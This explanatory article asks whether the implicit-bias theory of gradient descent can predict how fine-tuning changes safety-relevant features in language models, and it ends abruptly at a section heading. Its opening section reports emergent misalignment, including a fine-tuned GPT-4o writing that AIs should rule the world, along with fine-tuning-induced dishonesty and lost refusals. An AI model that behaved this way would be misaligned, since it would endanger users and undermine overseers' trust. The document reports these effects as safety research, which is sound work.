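# Can the implicit bias of gradient descent predict where fine-tuning puts safety-relevant features?

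## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further, after its main training, on a smaller, specialised dataset. AI companies fine-tune large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write better code. Their customers often fine-tune the models again, to adapt them to medicine or to a school's homework help. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Because many tasks depend on the same weights, an adjustment for one purpose can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic, in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

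A developer would like to know about such side effects before the training run, or at least before release. Some theorems about gradient descent, the standard training procedure, might help. Many settings of the weights usually fit the training data equally well, and the theorems describe which of them gradient descent tends to reach. The question is whether they can predict what fine-tuning does to the parts of a language model's internal representation that matter for safety.

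### Two side effects

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues found the best-known case by accident. They reported it in February 2025, and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML that year and in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but when the researchers asked it for three philosophical thoughts, it also wrote that AIs should rule the world. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that it gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for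 broad misaligned behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

The 6% figure is fairer than the 20% one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 6% comes from 48 questions fixed in advance, while the team picked the eight questions behind the 20% afterwards, because the answers were interesting. Other studies have reproduced the effect, though unevenly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B gave over 95% aligned answers before training on wrong advice and over 40% misaligned answers afterwards. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure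 code, only two became misaligned on both random seeds. The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two, had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment at that point.

Even the effect of model size on misalignment is unsettled. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, whereas Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, counted 97, 63 and 6 misaligned answers from Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The two groups used different test questions, and Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the score of a model fine-tuned on secure code, so the results may not conflict. Details of the data also affect the results. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed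 to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent effect came from a quirk in the lengths of the responses.

The second side effect, loss of refusal, was reported earlier and doesn't require harmful training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a common, harmless set of instructions and helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through the data, the share of responses with the worst score had risen from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had nearly as large an effect. For Llama-2, they used the officially recommended settings. A higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer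 examples per update) generally made the loss of refusal worse.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye and colleagues tested foresight more systematically. They built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with odd side effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict, for 64 of them, a behaviour that the data would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. So the data contain usable clues that people mostly miss. Filtering out the bad examples doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe small sets of prompts where deleting the examples left an unwanted behaviour in place, but having a different model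 write the answers removed it.

### Features as vectors

When a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). This list is the layer's activation, and it can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in this activation space. The activation is then a sum, h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. This is a hypothesis, and a good deal of evidence supports it. It is less clear what should count as a feature, and Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions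 without insisting on any of them.

In a toy space with two dimensions, the direction for insecure code might be (1, 0) and the direction for toxic language (0.6, 0.8). The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and both of these vectors have norm 1. If training turned the second into (1.2, 1.6), its norm would be 2, and the same amount of toxicity would move the activation twice as far. The cosine of the angle between two vectors compares their orientations. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their norms. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries. Here the cosine is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. A cosine of 0 means the directions are orthogonal (at right angles).

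Suppose some text contains insecure code at strength 2 and nothing toxic, so the activation is (2, 0). A later layer that measures toxicity by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) gets 1.2, although the true value is zero. This error is called interference, which is the change in one feature's reading when another feature that isn't orthogonal to it becomes active.

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A two-dimensional space has only two orthogonal directions, so if a network stores three features there, some of their directions must overlap and the features can interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, where every pair has a cosine of −0.5. If one feature is active at strength t, the activation's dot products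 with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, which are the features' exact values. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

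Shi and colleagues review a classical bound on how much overlap crowding alone forces. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of size √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more. For three directions in a plane, this gives 0.5, which matches the arrangement above. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it gives only 0.03. Crowding alone therefore does not explain a cosine of, say, 0.3 between two particular features in a wide layer, which leaves something for a theory of training to explain.

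In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, very wide network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million entries. These estimates are not always good. An SAE can split one feature into several, and Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

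Doubling a dictionary direction d and halving f leaves the product f·d unchanged, so the length of d means little until we fix the scale of f. A difference between two average activations, such as the refusal direction (the average on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones), does not have this problem, because its length is a measured distance in activation space.

### Weights and activations

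Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without an explicit penalty favoring them. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so two networks can agree on every training example and disagree on other inputs. The loss function scores only the training examples, so which of these networks training reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the known results. The simplest are that gradient descent reaches the solution closest to its starting point in linear regression, and approaches the boundary with the widest margin for a linear classifier. Fine-tuning data also leaves much of a model's behavior unspecified. For example, a few thousand coding examples don't specify how a model should answer a question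 about its wishes.

The theorems, however, concern either the weights or the function that the network computes from input to output. Researchers measure safety-relevant features in the activations, so applying the theorems to these features requires further argument. Knowing that a weight change is small, for example, is not enough to tell which activations it moves. In a single layer that computes h = Wx, a weight change ΔW moves the activation by ΔWx, which depends on the input. If ΔW has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the activation for the input (1, 0) moves by one unit and the activation for (0, 1) does not move.

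The problem is worse for angles. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply an invertible transformation to a model's word embeddings (its first-layer vectors), undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. In the toy example, suppose we shrink the second coordinate to a quarter of its size and multiply the next layer's weights on that coordinate by four. Every output stays the same, but the toxic direction becomes (0.6, 0.2). Its cosine with the insecure-code direction rises from 0.6 to about 0.95, so the angle between them falls from 53 degrees to 18. A theorem that determines only the model's function therefore cannot determine the angle, at least where the architecture allows this kind of rescaling. A theorem about the weights has a better chance, because the two versions of the model have weights of different sizes and gradient descent may favour one of them. This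 is the main reason to hope that implicit bias can help predict feature geometry at all.

### What counts as a prediction

The literature uses "predict" in several senses. For a developer deciding whether to run a training job, a prediction is something that can be computed beforehand from the starting model, the data and the training method. The method is included because learning rates and stopping times substantially changed the results above. A quantity measured on the trained model counts as an explanation, not a prediction, even if it fits perfectly.

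By that standard, *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) explains the side effects of fine-tuning rather than predicting them, because its method compares the model before training with the model after. The paper presents this as prediction in its subtitle and reports accuracy of up to 95%. The "toxic persona" feature of Wang and colleagues also counts as an explanation. It is useful because it can sometimes flag a misaligned model before ordinary tests do, but only after the model has been trained.

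Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test prompt lies from the fine-tuning data in the starting model's activations, and found that the fine-tuned model gave worse answers to nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The distances can be computed before fine-tuning, but the headline number uses whichever layer correlated best with the results afterward. The correlation also appears across many other layers, so choosing the layer this way probably inflates the number but doesn't create the correlation.

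The language model that scored 86% for Ye and colleagues passes the timing test because it was given only the data, and it used no theorem. The theory should therefore either do better or provide what reading the data does not, such as how large a change will be and when in training it will appear.

The theory would have to predict the norms, angles and overlap of safety-relevant features. The norm reflects how much fine-tuning strengthens or weakens a feature, and the angle is where the changed feature points relative to others, such as toxicity or refusal. In the toy example, strengthening insecure code by 2 raises the toxicity reading by 1.2 if the cosine between the two features is 0.6, but by only 0.1 if it is 0.05. Minegishi and colleagues base their account of emergent misalignment on this arithmetic. Overlap describes how the whole set of features shares the available dimensions,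 and how much interference each feature picks up from all the others together.

Even a correct answer on all of these would describe only geometry and would not establish how the model behaves. A feature can be easy to read from the activations without the network using it, so Shi and colleagues rank evidence that a feature is present below evidence from changing it and observing the output. Wang and colleagues have the stronger kind of evidence for GPT-4o. Adding the toxic persona direction to the activations made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

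## Which solution does gradient descent pick in linear networks?

We start with linear models because we can work out exactly which solution gradient descent picks for them. A linear model outputs w·x, the dot product of a weight vector w and an input x. Language models are not linear, but some of the results below also apply to any network whose weights barely change during training.

### The nearest solution

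Suppose the model is trained to output the target yₙ on each input xₙ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient of this loss is the sum of (w·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ over all the examples, so each step of gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to w. However long training runs, the total change in w stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all sums of their multiples.

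This is enough to identify the final solution. Let w₀ be the starting point, w* the solution that training reaches, and w′ any other solution that fits the data. Since w* and w′ give the same output on every training input, their difference is orthogonal to all the inputs. The change w* − w₀ lies in the span of the inputs, so it is orthogonal to w′ − w*. Pythagoras then gives

‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w′ − w*‖² + ‖w* − w₀‖²,

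so w′ is farther from the start than w* is. Gradient descent reaches the nearest solution, although the loss contains no term for distance.

A linear model with weights (a, b) fits a single training example with input (2, 1) and target 5 whenever 2a + b = 5, so (2, 1), (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and infinitely many other weights have zero loss. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the input to the weights. Starting from zero, it therefore reaches (2, 1), the only multiple of the input that fits. Starting from (1, 1), it adds 0.4 times the input and stops at (1.8, 1.4). The choice of solution matters on new inputs such as (0, 1), where weights (2, 1) give an output of 1 and weights (2.5, 0) give 0.

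### Same data, different network

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a "diagonal linear network", which computes the same functions but trains differently. Each weight is a difference of two squares: a = p₁² − q₁² and b = p₂² − q₂². Gradient descent adjusts the p's and q's, which all start at the same value α, so a and b start at zero whatever α is.

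The gradient for p₁ is proportional to p₁, so p₁ grows like money earning compound interest, with an interest rate proportional to its input. In the example, the inputs are 2 and 1, so p₁ grows a hundredfold while p₂ grows tenfold. If α is tiny, a nearly reaches 2.5 and fits the data while b is still close to zero. As α goes to zero, the network's solution approaches (2.5, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). This solution and (2, 1) both fit the same data with zero loss, but their directions are about 27 degrees apart.

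Woodworth and colleagues also derived the exact answer for every α, assuming gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) that reaches zero loss. The network arrives at the solution that minimizes the sum of α²q(β/α²) over the weights β, here a and b, where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α favours a small sum of squares. For large z, it grows only slightly faster than |z|, so a small α favours a small sum of absolute values. For 2a + b = 5, the formula gives:

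| Starting value α | a | b | Angle from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 | 2° |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.16 | 23° |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 | 26° |

The sparse limit is usually harder to reach than in this example. If the input were (1.1, 1), the two weights would grow at nearly the same rate, so α = 0.01 would give about (3.36, 1.30), far from the sparse solution (4.55, 0). Woodworth and colleagues prove that α must be exponentially small for some problems. Deeper diagonal networks reach the sparse limit at less extreme values of α.

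The sparsity also depends on the architecture. Vardi cites results for fully connected two-layer linear networks, where every input feature feeds every hidden unit. When their initial weights are tiny, these networks reach the solution with the smallest ordinary norm, which in the example is again (2, 1). So the data and a small initialization don't determine even the direction of a two-number weight vector unless the architecture is also fixed.

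With two layers, the rule that gradient descent makes the smallest possible change to the trainable weights, here the p's and q's, is only an approximation. Woodworth and colleagues found that the rule gives the same function as gradient descent at both extremes of α but a different one in between.

### Lazy and rich training

At α = 10, the p's and q's have to change by only about 0.5% to fit the example. Over such a short distance, the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training: the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation at the start,

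f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀)·∇f(w₀, x).

The right-hand side is a linear model whose input is the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) instead of x. The argument about the nearest solution therefore applies to any smooth network that trains lazily on squared error. But at α = 0.01, p₁ grows about 158-fold and the gradients change completely. This is the rich regime, in which a network's internal features can change substantially.

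To tell the regimes apart, Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that one can compute at the start. For squared error, training is lazy if

(initial error) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. The slope measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and the curvature measures how quickly that response changes as the weights move. With a steep slope, the weights don't have to move far, and with low curvature, moving them changes little. Larger initial weights shrink this ratio in many standard networks, provided that the initial output stays bounded. That is why initialization scale can move training from rich to lazy. A small initial error also helps, which will matter for networks that start from pretrained weights.

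In the lazy regime, the relative sizes of the starting weights matter too. Suppose p₂ and q₂ start twice as large as p₁ and q₁. Woodworth and colleagues' general formula then gives (1.25, 2.5) for very large starting weights, because the same error changes larger weights more. For very small starting weights, the solution is still (2.5, 0).

Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks performed worse when forced to train lazily, so lazy training is unlikely to explain their success. In experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, standard initializations were near the boundary between the regimes. This makes prediction harder, because the simple formulas hold at the extremes.

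### Classification, where the norm never settles

Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Its two-class version is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), where w is the weight vector, x is the input, and the label y is 1 or −1. The example's score, y w·x, is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. If some w classifies every example correctly, the data are separable, and scaling up that w always lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights grow without limit.

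The direction of the weights still converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that it approaches the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector whose smallest score is largest. This happens because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−score). An example with score 10 contributes about 7 times as much as one with score 12. Once w has doubled in length, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors, have any noticeable effect. The weight vector becomes a combination of these, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

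The rate of growth also follows from the exponential. With one weight and one example at x = 1, the weight moves at a speed of about e^(−w), and the solution of dw/dt = e^(−w) is w = log(t + constant). In general,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps and ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Its length is 1/γ, where γ is the maximum margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and contains whatever is left of the starting point.

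The weight norm therefore has no final value to predict. The theorem gives a growth rate of 1/γ per unit of log t, so weights grow faster on data that are harder to separate, but predicting the norm also requires knowing when training stops. Doubling the norm means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

The angle converges slowly for the same reason. The remainder stays roughly the same size while the weight vector grows only logarithmically, so the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t. A weight vector that is 10 degrees off after a thousand steps would still be about 5 degrees off after a million. The training loss falls like 1/t, so it drops about a thousandfold over the same period. A very small loss is therefore not evidence that the direction has converged.

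Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a nonlinear network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss more than doubled because larger weights make the network assign higher probability to its remaining wrong answers. The theorem covers only linear models. A weaker version for nonlinear homogeneous networks guarantees only a KKT point.

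In the limit, the starting point has no effect on the direction, unlike with squared error. But the loss can have to become extremely small before the solution approaches that limit. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) found that diagonal networks of depth D, trained on an exponential loss from starting scale α, leave the lazy regime only when the loss falls to about e^(−cα^D), for some constant c. If c were 1, a two-layer network with α = 10 would have to reach a loss of around 10⁻⁴³. Some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At realistic losses and starting scales, the simulated solutions matched neither the lazy-regime solution nor the limiting one.

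The limiting direction also depends on the optimizer. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and random batches did not change it, but Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, did. Most language models are trained with variants of Adam, so this theorem doesn't directly give their limiting direction.

### Several layers

A deep linear network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in turn, W_L⋯W₂W₁x. The product is a single matrix, so depth adds no new functions. But depth changes which solutions training reaches, and it creates hidden activations, whose angles and norms we want to predict.

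Any matrix splits into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of modes with nonzero strength. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) studied networks with a single output, trained on separable data with losses such as the logistic loss. Each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-1 matrix. Adjacent layers also align, meaning that the output direction of one layer's remaining mode matches the input direction of the next layer's. For the logistic loss, if the support vectors span the input space, the product of the weight matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, as in the one-layer case.

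The proof rests on a conservation law. Under gradient flow, the difference

WₖWₖᵀ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁

between adjacent layers never changes. The weights grow without limit, so this fixed difference becomes negligible, and the two layers come to share their singular values and the directions where they meet. The last layer has only one output, so its rank is 1, and the other layers have to match it. The result also gives a number. The squared Frobenius norm of a layer (the sum of its squared entries) exceeds its squared largest singular value by at most a constant D, which depends only on the initial weights. If D is 4 and the largest singular value reaches 10, the stable rank, which is the ratio of those two squares, is at most 1.04.

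With many outputs, training still favours low rank, though not always rank 1. The standard test is matrix completion, in which a network fills in a matrix from some of its entries. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that a singular value σ of the product of N layers changes at a rate proportional to Nσ^(2−2/N). With one layer, the rate does not depend on σ. Given the same gradient of the loss with respect to each, a singular value of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 with two layers, and about 460 times more slowly with three. Singular values that start small therefore stay small unless that gradient is large, and the effect grows with depth.

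Earlier researchers had conjectured that two-layer networks minimize the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. When Arora and colleagues trained their networks on only a small number of entries from a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, the networks found solutions with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of rank.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a case where gradient flow minimizes no norm. The data fix three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, with 1 in both off-diagonal corners and 0 at the bottom right, and leave the top-left entry x free. Any matrix that fits the data has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. But gradient flow on a product of matrices can't change the sign of the determinant, and about half of random starts have a positive determinant. From such a start,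 x times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries. As that product approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, the magnitude of x must grow without bound. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, even though x = 0 would fit the data with a small norm. Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank 1. At x = 100, its singular values are about 100 and 0.01.

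The case is contrived, and Razin and Cohen show that the effect fades as the bottom-right entry moves away from zero. Still, it is a reason not to predict the size of a learned feature by looking for the smallest weights that fit.

### From singular values to angles

For squared error, one can calculate the whole course of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, considered two-layer networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The correlations between inputs and targets form a matrix, and its modes are what the network has to learn. If the initial weights are small, equal in size across the two layers and set up so that the modes don't mix, the network's strength u in a mode of true strength s follows

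du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ,

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger modes first. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found the formula a reasonable approximation for random small starts and for one nonlinear network, though they expected the nonlinear match to depend on the task.

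Suppose two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.001. The network has half learned the first after 1.04τ and the second after 3.45τ. These times are predictions in the strict sense, because the strengths come from the training data and the other values come from the training setup. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned its coding task well before it became misaligned. This looks a bit like a strong mode followed by a weak one, but without strengths computed beforehand, the comparison is only an analogy.

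The same calculation gives the angles between hidden activations. If the two layers start out balanced, so that the conserved difference between them is zero, they must share each mode equally. The first layer then multiplies a mode by √u, and so does the second. Let the two modes read the first and second input coordinates. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, produce the hidden activations (√u₁, √u₂) and (√u₁, −√u₂), up to a rotation that depends on the initial weights and affects no norm or angle. The cosine between them is

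(u₁ − u₂) / (u₁ + u₂).

At the start, the strengths are equal and the angle is 90 degrees. At time 2τ, the network has learned the first mode almost completely and the second hardly at all (u₁ = 4.00, u₂ = 0.05), and the angle is 13 degrees. By the end of training, the angle has widened to 53 degrees. The norm of each activation rises from about 0.04 to 2.0 at time 2τ and ends at 2.2.

So two unrelated inputs can become nearly parallel inside the network during training and then separate again, and their final angle depends on when training stops. In this case, gradient flow keeps the layers balanced. This answers the objection that one can stretch the hidden activations and undo the stretch in the next layer without changing any output, because such a stretch would unbalance the layers. In the lazy regime, the weights hardly move, so the hidden angles stay close to their initial values.

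These predictions require knowing the correlations between inputs and targets, the architecture, the loss, the optimizer, the scale and balance of the initial weights, and the stopping time. For a small linear network, all of these are available before training. For a language model, we can still look up the training settings and measure the initial weights, but the inputs whose correlations matter are internal activations, which may change during training.

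## What does the theory fix in nonlinear networks, and what does it leave open?

For a linear network, we can often write down the solution that training reaches. Language models put nonlinear functions such as the ReLU between their layers, and the main theorem for such networks is weaker. It gives equations that the trained weights must satisfy, but these can have many solutions.

### Homogeneous networks

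The theorem covers homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ, x) = c^L f(θ, x).

A ReLU network has this property if it has no biases, the constants that many networks add to a neuron's input. Since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), multiplying a ReLU's input by c multiplies its output by c. Each layer of weights contributes one factor of c, so L is the number of layers. For example, 3·ReLU(1·x) equals 6 at x = 2. Doubling both weights gives 6·ReLU(2·2) = 24, four times as much. With an output bias of 1, doubling the weights and the bias would raise the output from 7 to 26 instead of 28.

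Scaling up the parameters θ of a homogeneous classifier changes its scores but not its decisions, so the decisions depend only on the direction of θ. One can compare directions by their normalized margin, which is the lowest score y f(θ, x) across the training examples, divided by ‖θ‖^L.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that the loss falls exponentially with the score, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do. They also assume that at some point the total training loss drops so low (below log 2 for the logistic loss) that the network must be classifying every example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and any limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

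minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the weights converge to a single direction. Finding the smallest weights for a given margin is equivalent to finding the widest margin for a given weight norm, so the result resembles the linear one. But a KKT point only meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, so it may not be one, just as a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum.

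The proof splits the movement of the weight vector θ into a part along θ, which lengthens it, and a part at right angles, which turns it. Homogeneity determines the lengthening, because the dot product of θ with the gradient of a score is L times that score. Lyu and Li show that any turning raises the smoothed margin, which has an upper limit, so the turning must eventually shrink toward zero.

This takes a very long time. The weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), so doubling the norm of a three-layer network requires raising the number of steps to the eighth power. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising. Increasing the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with the training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

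### The equations for a single neuron

Take a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), where wⱼ contains the input weights of hidden neuron j and vⱼ is its output weight. The vector wⱼ is the direction that the neuron responds to, which makes it the closest thing in this theory to a feature direction. At a KKT point, each example i has a coefficient λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over the examples that activate neuron j, and

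vⱼ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ReLU(wⱼ·xᵢ), summed over all examples.

The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless example i lies exactly on the margin, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. So each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of margin examples. If vⱼ is positive, examples labelled 1 pull the vector towards themselves and examples labelled −1 push it away. Taking the dot product of the first equation with wⱼ and using the second gives

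‖wⱼ‖² = vⱼ².

The input weights of a neuron therefore have the same norm as its output weight.

The equations don't determine how two neurons that point the same way split their combined output. If their input norms are r₁ and r₂, that output depends only on r₁² + r₂², so (2, 0) and (√2, √2) give the same result. The equations also don't determine which examples activate which neuron. In deeper networks, the previous layer's activations replace xᵢ, and training changes those too.

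The coefficients and the activation pattern are usually known only after training, so we can use the equations to explain the result but not to predict it. Lyu and Li also show that, for smooth networks, the limit is exactly the maximum-margin solution for a linear approximation of the network. But that approximation is taken at the limit, so we can't compute it before training either.

### A case that can be solved

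*Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which the equations have only one solution. The networks use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant γ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. Training changes only the first layer, and the output weights stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, where m is the number of neurons.

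The training examples must be nearly orthogonal. For n examples of equal length, no pair may have a cosine larger in size than γ³/(3n). Every example then ends up on the margin. All neurons with a positive output weight have the same weight vector v, and all neurons with a negative one have the same vector u:

v ∝ P − γN and u ∝ N − γP,

where P is the sum of λᵢxᵢ over the positive examples and N is the sum over the negative ones. The weight matrix has rank at most 2, however many neurons there are, and it is the unique global optimum of the margin problem.

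This makes it possible to predict the angle between v and u from the data and the architecture alone, provided that training runs long enough. Suppose the examples are exactly orthogonal and have equal norm, half of them are positive, and half of the neurons have positive output weights. All the coefficients are then equal, and the cosine of the angle is −2γ/(1 + γ²). The angle is 101 degrees for γ = 0.1 and 143 degrees for γ = 0.5.

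But the orthogonality condition is very strict. With 100 examples and γ = 0.5, the cosine between any two examples cannot exceed about 0.0004. Random vectors would need tens of millions of dimensions to meet this limit, while a layer of a language model has thousands.

The low rank seems more robust than the exact formula. For small random starting weights and a smoothed leaky ReLU, Frei and colleagues proved that a single step of gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the network or the dataset, and that the rank stays below a constant for the rest of training. They then trained a network with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 photographs, which don't satisfy the condition. With small starting weights, the stable rank quickly fell to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. With TensorFlow's standard initialization, it never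 fell below 74. So the low rank depends on small starting weights, which a pretrained model doesn't have.

### When training misses the best margin

In general, the starting weights influence which examples activate which neurons, and training can't always correct a bad start. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves this for a ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1.

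Suppose the first neuron starts active on both examples, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron gets no gradient and never changes. The first neuron turns towards (0, 1), halfway between the examples, and grows until the second is negligible. Scaled to a margin of 1, the first neuron has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, so the squared norm of all the weights is 8. These weights satisfy the KKT equations with both coefficients equal to 2.

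However, a network with a separate neuron pointing at each example needs a squared norm of only 3.88. The trained solution isn't a local optimum, because having the idle neuron produce a little of the output reduces the norm. If the second coordinate of the examples were 0.01 instead of ¼, the squared norm would be 200 for the trained solution and 4 for the network with a separate neuron for each example.

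The two solutions give the same outputs on the training data, but one has a single active neuron at 76 degrees to each example, while the other has two neurons 152 degrees apart. On the new input (1, 0), the first solution outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.94.

If both neurons' initial directions are random, this start comes up only about 0.6% of the time. But training can also fail without idle neurons. Vardi and colleagues construct a ReLU network with four neurons, all with nonzero weights at the end, that reaches a KKT point that isn't a local optimum. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, they guarantee a local optimum if every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every example. That condition isn't always enough with three or more layers. Fully connected linear networks, by contrast, reach the global optimum at any depth.

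Like Razin and Cohen's matrix example, this is a reason not to assume that training finds the smallest weights that fit.

### The optimizer changes the norm

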